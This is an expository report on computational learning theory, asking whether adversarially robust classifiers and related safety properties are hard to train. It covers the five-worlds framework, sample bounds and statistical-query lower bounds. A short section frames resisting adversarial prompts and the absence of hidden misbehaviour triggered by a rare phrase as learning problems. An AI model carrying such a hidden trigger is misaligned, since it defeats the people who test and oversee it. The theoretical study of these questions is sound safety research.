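# Safety properties that are learnable in principle but computationally hard to train

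## Existence, data and computation: the basic distinctions

Developers want machine-learning models to have certain safety properties, such as keeping to the right answer when someone tampers with the input, reporting honestly, or behaving on rare inputs as they do on common ones. They rely mostly on training to produce these properties. A training algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model does well on a collection of examples. Even if a safe model exists, training may fail to find it for two reasons. There may be too few examples to distinguish the safe model from unsafe ones that fit them equally well. Or there may be enough examples, but every procedure that finds the safe model takes impractically long to run. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what such procedures can achieve, treats these as separate obstacles. Its sharpest results on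 computing time concern one safety property, robustness to adversarial perturbations, on tasks that researchers built for the purpose.

### Robust classifiers

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, for instance "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Its ordinary error is the probability of a wrong label on a random input. To define robustness one first fixes a perturbation set, the changes to an input that an adversary may make. With images, a common choice lets the adversary alter each pixel by at most a fixed small amount; with strings of bits, the adversary may flip up to a given number of them. The robust error of a classifier h is then

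robust error(h) = Pr[ some allowed change z gives h(x + z) ≠ y ],

where x is a random input and y its correct label. A single successful change makes x count as an error, however many others h withstands. A robust classifier is one whose robust error is low.

The adversary may also leave x unchanged, so robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, and it can be far larger. In 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that ordinary classifiers labelled more than 95% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, while the best defended classifier of the time had an accuracy below 50% against changes of about 0.01 per pixel.

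Some definitions compare h(x + z) with the correct label of x + z rather than that of x. The two versions agree as long as no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, which is the usual reason for keeping perturbations small.

### Learning from examples

The standard model of learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Servedio sets out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), an unknown target function f belongs to a known class of functions. The learner is an algorithm that receives random inputs x from an unknown distribution, each with its label f(x). It must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and the ε allows for inputs too rare to appear in the draw. The learner's sample complexity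 is the number of examples it uses, and its running time is the number of steps it takes.

Take the class of conjunctions, rules such as "red and not metal" over n yes-or-no attributes. Each attribute can appear in the rule, appear negated or be absent, which makes 3^n rules. How many examples does it take to find a good one? A rule with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding up this probability over all the bad rules in a class H shows that

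m = (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples are enough for every surviving rule to be good, with probability 1 − δ. For 100 attributes and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 11,450 examples to choose among some 5 × 10^47 rules.

The formula does not account for running time. A computer that tested 10^18 rules a second would need more than 10^22 years to test them all. But conjunctions have a much faster algorithm, which starts with the rule that requires every attribute and its negation, then uses each positive example to remove the requirements it violates. This takes one pass over the data. A very large set of candidate rules therefore does not prove that learning is hard, because someone may still find a faster algorithm.

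Richer classes may not have the shortcut. Servedio points out that the same counting argument covers all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes neural networks of polynomial size at fixed numerical precision. Polynomially many examples are enough to identify a good circuit, but finding a circuit that fits them is often computationally hard.

For classes with infinitely many members, the usual measure of richness is not ln |H| but the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. In ordinary PAC learning, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which, like ln |H|, does not measure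 the computation needed to learn from them.

A proper learner must output a member of the class that contains the target, while an improper learner may output any predictor that runs fast enough. This freedom can make learning much faster. For example, consider rules over n variables that join k conjunctions by "or". Nobody knows a fast method for finding a rule of this form that fits given data, even for k = 3. But every such rule can also be written as a list of conditions that must all hold, each offering at most k alternatives, and a learner that outputs such a list runs in time of about n^k.

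In this report, an algorithm is "fast" or "efficient" if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the problem size, n. At n = 100, n^2 is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. The convention is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^10 steps counts as efficient even though it needs 10^30 steps when n is 1,000.

### Five worlds

With these terms one can list the reasons why every known classifier for some task might fail under attack. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, distinguish five possible worlds:

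- World 1: no robust classifier exists, whatever the data or computing power.
- World 2: a robust classifier exists, but every one is too slow to run.
- World 3: an efficient robust classifier exists, but learning one takes too many examples.
- World 4: an efficient robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples determines one, but training takes too much computation.
- World 5: robust classifiers are efficient to run and to train from moderate data, though possibly nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

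The list comes from two earlier papers. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed four hypotheses, which correspond to Worlds 1, 3, 4 and 5, so hard training is their hypothesis 3. The follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added World 2.

In World 4, the computational gap, a good model exists and the data suffice, but no efficient algorithm can find the model from the data. The other worlds are easy to mistake for this one because in each of them, all we observe is a classifier that keeps failing. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn discuss an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres of different radii. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, but a simple rule that uses only a point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly. The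 failure therefore came from the networks and was not evidence that the task belonged to World 1.

World 1 looks unlikely for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, because people do them with few errors, even under perturbations that defeat machines. Human vision is weaker evidence against World 2, though it suggests that a robust classifier need not be impossibly slow. It provides almost no evidence about Worlds 3 and 4, since nobody knows how much data and computation went into it through evolution and childhood.

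Researchers have constructed tasks for each of the first four worlds. Which world a task belongs to can depend on the size of the perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues observed that the known efficient classifier for the follow-up paper's task corrects only a constant number of flipped bits. A robust classifier still exists for larger perturbations, but whether an efficient one exists is an open question in number theory. The task is therefore in World 4 for small perturbations and may be in World 2 for larger ones.

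### Why proofs of hardness come with conditions

Worlds 4 and 5 are the hardest pair to tell apart because years of failed attempts at robust training are compatible with both. Only a proof that no efficient training algorithm exists would place a task in World 4 for certain, and nobody can currently give such a proof without relying on unproven assumptions.

It is hard to prove unconditionally that some class of polynomial-size circuits is hard to learn, because the proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. An efficient algorithm can check whether a given circuit fits a set of labelled examples. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could also find a circuit that fits, and every class of polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently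 learnable. The same obstacle applies to robust learning. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task in World 4, under their definition of hardness, yields a one-way function (one that is easy to compute and hard to invert), and one-way functions can exist only if P and NP differ.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the problem was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had by then settled several similarly famous problems. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

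One of the two substitutes researchers have for an unconditional proof is to prove hardness outright for a restricted kind of algorithm. The VP ≠ VNP theorem, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026, is an example. It shows that a polynomial called the permanent has no small circuits built from addition and multiplication alone, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In learning theory the favourite restriction is to statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn chose it partly because most known learning methods fit it. An algorithm outside the restricted kind may still succeed.

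The other substitute is a reduction, which shows that an efficient learner for the task would also solve some problem that people believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. The theorem is then only as secure as that belief, and events in 2026 undermined some beliefs of this sort. Many results in complexity theory had rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that testing whether a certain simple kind of logical formula with n variables can be true takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. The consequences that people had drawn from the hypothesis have lost their support but are not necessarily false, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had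 found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

A hardness result is more secure when it assumes less. The task in the 2018 follow-up paper depends on the hardness of factoring, so a fast factoring algorithm would remove the reason to think the task is hard. One of the tasks that Degwekar and colleagues built is hard as long as any one-way function exists.

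The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also shows that an algorithm can be efficient in the limit but not useful in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the refutation's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. Refuting a hardness assumption therefore doesn't necessarily make any training run shorter.

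### Worst case and average case

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave most questions about training open, because it would only show that some problems are hard in the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs, which may be rare. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the inputs from a stated distribution. For example, if P ≠ NP, it is hard in the worst case to find the largest group of people in a social network who are all friends with one another. Every efficient algorithm for this problem would fail on some networks, but not necessarily on Facebook's.

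A PAC learner must succeed for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs, so a class is not efficiently learnable if every efficient learner fails for at least one combination of target and distribution. That combination may have nothing in common with photographs or English text. Theorems showing that neural networks are hard to learn are therefore consistent with the fact that training them works in practice.

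The assumptions behind a hardness theorem depend on whether it restricts the form of the learner's output. According to Servedio, hardness results for learners that must answer in a prescribed form can rest on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Results that cover every form of output need average-case assumptions, which are stronger. These often come from cryptography, since a cipher is useful only if a randomly chosen key is hard to break. They also lead to a stronger conclusion, that every efficient learner fails on a specific, samplable distribution of examples. Degwekar and colleagues go further and require a single efficient adversary whose altered examples no efficiently learned classifier can label noticeably better than a coin toss. But researchers designed the distribution, and a separate argument is needed to establish whether anything like it occurs in practice.

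### Other safety properties in the same terms

Several properties that matter for alignment, which means AI systems acting as people intend, are similar enough to robustness that the same question applies to them. Learning to resist adversarial prompts, for example, would mean using examples of requests and proper responses to find a model that responds properly to every wording an attacker might choose. The perturbation set would contain all those wordings, and they would not all be within a small distance of the original request.

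Learning honest reporting means finding a model whose statements match the information it has, including on questions where the people labelling the training data cannot check the answer. Learning agreement with human values means inferring, from a limited number of human judgements, a ranking of outcomes that people would also endorse in situations those judgements didn't cover. The PAC model leaves out part of the difficulty in both cases because it assumes that the training examples are correctly labelled.

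Learning the absence of hidden misbehaviour means finding a model that behaves well even on inputs so rare that the training examples almost never include them. Ordinary PAC learning does not guarantee this. A model with an error rate of one in a million can still misbehave every time a particular phrase appears, if the phrase is rare enough.

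## How many examples robust learning needs

A task belongs to World 4 only if a moderate number of examples can determine a robust classifier. In the worst case, robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. Theorists proved this in general only in 2026, and on particular data distributions robust learning can still need more.

### Finite families of candidates

The most direct way to look for a robust classifier is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which selects, from a fixed family of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples.

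Bubeck and colleagues proved that RERM needs few examples when the family F is finite. Suppose the best candidate has a robust error of at most α on each of the two labels, and a robust error of α + β would be acceptable. Then it is enough to have about

m = 4 (α + β) / β² × ln |F|

examples of each label. With α = β = 0.05, the factor in front of the logarithm is 160. For 2^1000 candidates ln |F| is about 693, so m is about 111,000.

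The proof for these numbers starts with a candidate whose robust error is 5%. By the Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a frequency is to stray far from its probability, this candidate has robust errors on more than 6% of 111,000 training examples with probability at most e^(−74). If it doesn't, a candidate whose robust error is above 10% can beat it only by having robust errors on at most 6% of the examples, which happens with probability at most e^(−888). There are at most 2^1000 such bad candidates, or about e^693, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most e^693 × e^(−888) = e^(−195). The candidate with the fewest robust errors on the training set therefore almost certainly has a robust error of at most 10%.

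This calculation does not depend on the size of the perturbation set. For a given candidate and example, either some allowed change produces a wrong label or none does, and these yes-or-no outcomes have the same statistics as in ordinary learning.

Doubling the family of candidates requires only about 111 more examples of each label, but it doubles the work of a naive search, which here would have to test all 2^1000 candidates. Even testing one candidate on one example means searching the perturbation set for a change that makes the candidate misclassify that example. Bubeck and colleagues therefore describe their method as a "possibly exponential-time algorithm".

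Bubeck and colleagues also extended the bound to infinite families of tasks, by picking a finite set of tasks such that every other task is close to one of them. If a neural network could generate the data from random noise, at least approximately, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the network's number of weights times its number of layers. Because of the approximation, the classifier can withstand only slightly smaller perturbations. They took these results as evidence against the hypothesis that lack of data explains adversarial examples.

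### Two Gaussian clouds

The main evidence on the other side comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied a very simple task, telling apart two clouds of points in n dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ has a size of about 1, and each coordinate of a data point has random noise of size about n^(1/4), so a single coordinate gives almost no information about the label, but all n together give a lot. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error below 1%. Multiplying the example by its label gives a vector w, and the classifier labels new points by the sign of their inner product with w.

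That classifier is fragile, as a rough calculation shows. On a typical new point, the inner product has size about n. An adversary who can change every coordinate by r can reduce it by r times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. After a single example, these coordinates are mostly noise of size n^(1/4), so the reduction is about r × n^(5/4), which exceeds n unless r is tiny. Averaging over m examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, so the reduction falls below n once m exceeds about r²√n.

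Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better. With fewer than about r²√n / log n examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, however much computing power it uses. The adversary in their proof shifts each point by the best estimate of θ that the training examples allow. With few examples, this estimate is small in every coordinate, so the adversary is allowed to make this shift. Afterward, no one who has seen only the training data can tell the two clouds apart.

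For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, which consist of 3,072 numbers, √n is about 55. This is a substantial increase in the number of examples needed, but it is only polynomial in n. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that the task amounts to choosing among roughly 2^n pairs of clouds, so by their own bound, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn a robust classifier.

The result also depends heavily on the data distribution. In a second model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Ordinary learning again takes one example, and linear classifiers again need many more to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example. Adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the number of examples a network needed to become robust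 on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

Even for the Gaussian clouds, the lower bound assumes that θ could point in any direction. An algorithm that starts with some knowledge of the right θ can need fewer examples than the bound, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that real images might also be less noisy than their clouds. Ordinary learning also needs unusually few examples in the Gaussian case. To find a linear classifier in n dimensions for an arbitrary distribution, a learner needs on the order of n examples even without an adversary, which is more than √n. So the Gaussian result is compatible with robust and ordinary learning needing the same number of examples in the worst case.

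Their experiments are harder to dismiss. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly, even when they were perturbed, but its test accuracy was about 87% on unperturbed images and only 47% on perturbed ones. Such a gap between training and test robustness is what one would expect if the network had too few training examples. Some of the missing examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability only requires that a classifier give the same label to an image and its perturbations, so it can be trained on unlabelled images. In their experiments, adding such images improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

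### A class that defeats every proper learner

The finite-family bound is of no use for an infinite class of classifiers. In ordinary learning, if such a class has finite VC dimension, any member that fits enough examples will do well on new ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a class of VC dimension 1, the simplest nontrivial kind, in which robustly fitting the training examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones, however many training examples there are.

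The construction uses 3m points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. There is one candidate classifier for every choice of m of these points. Each candidate assigns −1 to a single location in the perturbation set of each chosen point and +1 to everything else, including all 3m original points. No two candidates assign −1 to the same location, so no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

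Suppose the data consist of 2m of the 3m points, all labeled +1. The candidate whose holes lie near the other m points is perfectly robust. But a learner that sees m examples can't tell which of the remaining points belong to the data. If it must output a candidate from the class, it has to place m holes, and about half of them will land near points in the data, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues then combined such families for every m into one class, still of VC dimension 1, which no proper learner, including RERM, can learn robustly from any number of examples.

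An improper learner could answer +1 everywhere, which is always right here although no candidate does it. It could also take a majority vote of any three different candidates from the same family. No two candidates share a hole, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

Montasser and colleagues showed that every class with a finite VC dimension d can be learned robustly by voting. Their learner ran RERM on many small subsets of the data and combined the outputs by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the cases that the vote still gets wrong. The number of examples needed could grow exponentially with d, and with m examples the learner called RERM about m^d times. For d = 10 and 10,000 examples, that is 10^40 calls. Whether robustness required so much more data remained an open question for seven years.

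### Majority votes over subsamples

In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the number of examples need only grow in proportion to d. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently reached the same result in September, with a different proof, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both use bagging, an old technique that trains a classifier on each of many random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Here, RERM trains each classifier.

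Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof needs little more than counting. Start with m examples on which some member of the class makes no robust errors. For every subset A of the examples, let h_A be the classifier that RERM outputs when it trains on A. Now remove one example, hold a majority vote among the classifiers from all subsets that lack it, and check whether the vote has a robust error on the removed example. If it does, call the example a failure. However large m is, at most 60d of the examples are failures:

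1. For each failure i, pick a perturbation z_i on which the vote is wrong. A classifier h_A can be wrong at z_i only if A leaves out example i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on.
2. Half of all subsets leave out i, and since their vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong at z_i.
3. Let q be the number of failures. The average classifier is then wrong on at least q/4 of the chosen perturbations. No classifier is wrong on more than q, so at least one classifier in sixteen must be wrong on q/5 or more.
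4. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, when q is at least d (here e is about 2.718). So at least 2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d) subsets lead to one and the same pattern, which contains at least q/5 errors.
5. Each error in that pattern reveals an example that the subset left out. All these subsets therefore leave out the same q/5 examples or more, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that.
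6. It follows that 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d the left side is already larger, so q must be below 60d.

Because the examples are random and interchangeable, the removed example is as good a test as a new one. The expected robust error of the vote is therefore at most about 60d/m. For a class of VC dimension 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. Hanneke and Shaeiri get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ by repeating the vote on the first t examples for many values of t, then taking a majority vote over the results.

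Up to a constant factor, a robust error of ε then takes

m = (d + ln (1/δ)) / ε

examples, just as in ordinary learning, and the bound holds for every perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary requirement, which is proportional to 1/ε² instead, for classes in which even the best classifier makes some robust errors.

A vote can succeed even though each classifier in it may fail, which Montasser explains by the order of two steps. An adversary facing a single classifier first sees which perturbations fool it and then picks one, and such a perturbation may exist for almost every example. Against a vote, the adversary has to find one perturbation that fools half of the classifiers at once. For most examples no such perturbation exists, because classifiers trained on different subsamples are fooled by different perturbations.

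### The number of calls to RERM

These theorems reduce the data requirement to the minimum, but they assume that RERM can be carried out. The counting argument takes a vote over all 2^m subsets. A random selection of subsets works nearly as well, and how many are needed depends on the dual VC dimension of the class.

The dual VC dimension, written d*, swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers in the definition of the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers that the inputs can divide in every possible way. For a set of three classifiers to count, each of the eight possible combinations of labels must occur on some input. For example, there must be an input that all three label +1 and another that only the first labels +1.

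A vote among finitely many classifiers must be correct at every input an adversary might choose, and d* measures how many different ways the inputs can split the vote. Montasser's learner calls RERM a number of times proportional to d* + ln(1/δ). For halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a plane they fall on, d* equals d. For networks of simple threshold units, it is at most polynomial in d. In general, it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,097,151 for d = 20.

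Montasser proved that a robust learner cannot always succeed with fewer than d* calls to an ordinary minimizer. For every d and every number of examples, there is a collection of classes, each with VC dimension d and the maximal d*, such that any learner limited to d* − 1 calls has robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3 on at least one of them. In ordinary learning, three calls are enough to reach the optimal number of examples.

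The construction hides one perfectly robust classifier in a very large class. Nearly all the other classifiers have a robust error on any given training example, but the class is so large that, by chance, many of them have none on the whole training set. Each call returns one classifier, and the learner will almost certainly not receive the perfect one. For any d* − 1 classifiers it receives, there is a pair of inputs that half of them both label +1 and the other half both label −1, while the perfect classifier labels one input +1 and the other −1. The inputs are randomly shuffled, so the learner can't tell which is which. The adversary can present the first input when the correct label is +1 and the second when it is −1, so the learner can do little better than guess at random. More training data does not help, because the construction can make the class large enough for any given number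 of examples.

This lower bound is on the number of calls to RERM, and it applies only to learners that access the class solely through the classifiers RERM returns. An algorithm that exploits a particular class's structure might need far fewer calls, or none, so the theorem does not by itself establish a computational gap. The bound is not an obstacle for the many natural classes where d* is moderate, and Montasser concludes that robust learning is efficient whenever RERM is.

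The remaining difficulty is carrying out each call to RERM. RERM is efficient for some classes, such as halfspaces with suitable perturbation sets. For neural networks, developers approximate it with adversarial training, which alternates between finding perturbations that fool the current network and adjusting the network to withstand them. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues searched for each perturbation with ten small steps in the direction that most increased the network's error. Neither part of adversarial training is guaranteed to find the best solution, but the proofs about voting require RERM to find it. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote over adversarially trained networks might still reduce the gap between training and test robustness, but they leave this as a question for experiments.

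### Worst-case bounds and real datasets

Under the 2026 theorems, a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy can still be too small for robustness. The theorems compare worst cases, and real datasets are usually far from the worst case. For example, there are at most 2^320,000,000 networks with 10 million 32-bit weights. At 111 examples per doubling, the finite-family bound is about 35 billion examples of each label, and the corresponding bound for ordinary learning is more than 4 billion. Yet networks reach an ordinary accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10 after training on 50,000 images. Since ordinary learning can need so much less data than its worst-case bound, robust learning could need many times more data than ordinary learning on the same images without contradicting any theorem. The 47% test accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues measured may be an example of this difference.

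Sample bounds are more informative about tasks that researchers construct, because researchers can count the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues used their finite-family bound to show that a number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough to learn their own hard task robustly, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data. They also needed a bound on computation to place the task in World 4.

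## Proofs that learning from averages fails

Bubeck and colleagues proved their bound on computation only for algorithms that learn from averages over the data. Neural-network training works in nearly this way, so a task on which all such algorithms fail is a plausible candidate for World 4.

### The statistical query model

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data. A learner in this model chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution. It never sees individual examples. If q is 1 for pictures of cats with a dark top-left pixel and 0 for everything else, the answer is roughly the share of such pictures in the data. The learner can base each query on earlier answers, and then outputs a classifier.

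The precision of a query is τ, meaning that any answer within τ of the truth is allowed, even the least helpful one. A learner with examples can answer its own queries by averaging. Averaging 10,000 examples typically gives a precision of about 0.01, and answering T queries of precision τ takes roughly T/τ² examples. A precision of 2^(−n) would therefore take about 4^n examples, so a statistical query (SQ) algorithm counts as efficient only if it makes polynomially many queries and none requires exponentially fine precision.

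Gradient descent fits the model because the derivative of an average is also an average. Suppose a network with output h(x) trains on the squared difference between h(x) and the label y. As Zhao shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the gradient is

2 E[ h(x) ∇h(x) ] − 2 E[ y ∇h(x) ],

where E is the average over the data and ∇h(x) describes how the output changes with each parameter. The first term does not involve the labels. The second measures how strongly the labels correlate with certain functions of the input, which a learner can find out by statistical queries. With large batches of examples, the gradient that the computer calculates is close to this average. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard ways of training linear classifiers, also fit the model. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example,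 does not.

### Parity functions

The classic lower bound in this model concerns parity functions. For a subset S of the n input bits, the parity of S is +1 if an even number of the bits in S are ones, and −1 if the number is odd. Each of the 2^n subsets gives a different parity. The inputs are uniformly random strings, and the learner has to find out which parity produces the labels.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. When we multiply the parities of S and T, the bits in both sets cancel, leaving the parity of the bits in exactly one set. There is at least one such bit, and flipping it flips the sign of the product. The product is therefore +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero.

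Three bits give only eight inputs and eight parities, so we can check everything by hand. The table lists three of the parities. Its last column shows the majority function, which the learner might use in a query. Majority is −1 if at least two bits are ones and +1 otherwise.

| Input | Parity of bit 1 | Parity of bits 1, 2 | Parity of bits 1, 2, 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
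| 001 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 010 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 011 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 101 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 110 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 111 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the learner asks for the average of the label times the majority. If the label is the parity of bit 1, it agrees with the majority on six inputs and disagrees on two, so the average is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. By symmetry, bit 2 and bit 3 also give 1/2. The parity of all three bits gives −1/2. The three parities of two bits and the parity of the empty set, which is always +1, give 0. An answer of 0 therefore rules out the four parities with nonzero averages but doesn't help the learner choose among the other four.

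The squares of these eight correlations add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the sum is at most 1. This is because the parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the correlations are the coordinates of a vector whose length is at most 1.

It follows that at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with any one query. For all the others, 0 is an allowed answer, so a learner that keeps receiving 0 rules out at most 1/τ² candidates at a time. Finding the right parity can then take about

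2^n × τ²

queries. For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of some 10^30 candidates, and the learner needs about 10^24 queries.

More complicated queries don't help. When labels are +1 or −1, any query q(x, y) equals a function of x plus y times another function of x. The learner knows that the inputs are uniform, so it can compute the average of the first function without a query. Aiming for an approximately correct classifier doesn't help either. A classifier that is right on more than 75% of inputs has a correlation above 1/2 with the target, and no classifier can have a correlation that high with more than three parities.

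This matters for neural networks because a network whose width is proportional to n can represent every parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) concludes that polynomially many steps of gradient descent on the full dataset are not enough to learn every function such networks can represent. The result concerns the hardest target, so most targets may still be easy to learn.

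Parities are nevertheless easy to learn from individual examples. Suppose the inputs have three bits, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 for the bits in the unknown set and 0 for the others. If the input 110 is labelled odd, c₁ + c₂ is odd. If 011 is labelled even, c₂ + c₃ is even. If 100 is labelled odd, c₁ is odd. So c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = 0, which means the unknown set contains only bit 1. With 100 bits, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, solves the system in about a million steps. If random errors flip some of the labels, the equations contradict one another and the method fails. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) notes that it is an open problem whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find the parity in that case.

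An SQ lower bound is not enough to place a task in World 4, because averaging can lose information in the individual examples that a fast algorithm could use.

### A robust classifier hidden in a subspace

Bubeck and colleagues' task uses the same kind of counting, but with points in n-dimensional space instead of bit strings. It is built from two distributions on a line, A and B, that are easy to tell apart point by point but have nearly the same averages.

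A small version of the pair shows how this is possible. Let A put probability 1/2 on each of −1 and +1. Let B put probability 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and +√3. Under both distributions, the first three moments (the averages of t, t² and t³) are 0, 1 and 0, as they are for the standard Gaussian (the bell curve). Every polynomial of degree three or less therefore has the same average under A, B and the Gaussian, so these averages cannot distinguish them. But a single point is enough to tell A from B, because every possible value of A is at least 0.73 from every possible value of B.

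A suitable distribution on k points matches the first 2k − 1 moments of the Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues put A on p points and B on p + 1, so that both match at least the first p moments, and showed that the points of A stay at a distance of order 1/√p from those of B. They then added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/p to every point.

To hide this pattern, they chose k perpendicular directions at random in n-dimensional space. A point's coordinate along each of these directions comes from A for one class and from B for the other. In the remaining directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the k directions can classify a point by checking whether most of its coordinates along them lie near the values of A or those of B. This classifier is robust because an adversary would have to shift most of the k coordinates by about 1/√p each, a total change of about √(k/p).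 An earlier construction by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used a single hidden direction, so its classifier withstands changes of only about 1/√p.

A learner has to find the directions. Bubeck and colleagues considered a family of candidate subspaces whose number is exponential in a power of n. Any two of them are almost perpendicular: a vector of length 1 in one subspace has a component of length at most ε = n^(−0.49) in the other. For two candidates U and V, they measured the correlation

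χ(U, V) = E[ (P_U / G) × (P_V / G) ] − 1.

Here G is the density of Gaussian noise, P_U and P_V are the densities of one class when the hidden subspace is U or V, and the average is over points drawn from G. Like the correlation between two parities, χ(U, V) is zero if P_U and P_V differ from G in unrelated ways.

For two different subspaces, χ is tiny because the moments match. Each direction in V has only a small component inside U, so one can expand χ in powers of that component. Every term up to the power p vanishes because it contains a moment on which A (or B) agrees exactly with the Gaussian. The remainder is of order ε^(p+1). For n = 10,000 and p = 19, ε is about 0.011 and ε^20 is about 10^(−39), ignoring factors that depend on p and k.

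The number of queries a learner needs is then at least about

N × (τ² − a) / b,

where N is the number of candidates, a bounds the correlation between two different candidates, and b bounds the correlation of a candidate with itself. For parities, N = 2^n, a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 2^n × τ² as before. For the hidden subspaces, a is minute and b is far smaller than N, so the result is again exponential in a power of n. A learner that makes fewer queries can, for most choices of the subspace, receive exactly the answers that pure Gaussian noise would give, and for both classes.

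Up to this point, even ordinary classification is hard. In the last step, Bubeck and colleagues made it easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for every point of one class and a small number ρ for every point of the other. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no errors, and logistic regression finds one quickly. But an adversary who can move points by more than ρ can give this coordinate the same value in both classes. A robust classifier therefore has to use the hidden subspace, which a learner restricted to averages cannot find.

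The theorem has two parameters, ρ and γ, and holds whenever both are small enough. For large n, the tasks have these properties:

- Almost all data points lie within a distance of order √n from the origin.
- Some classifier withstands changes of length up to about √(1/γ), except on an exponentially small share of points. A number of examples proportional to n is enough to find a classifier that withstands such changes with a robust error of 1%.
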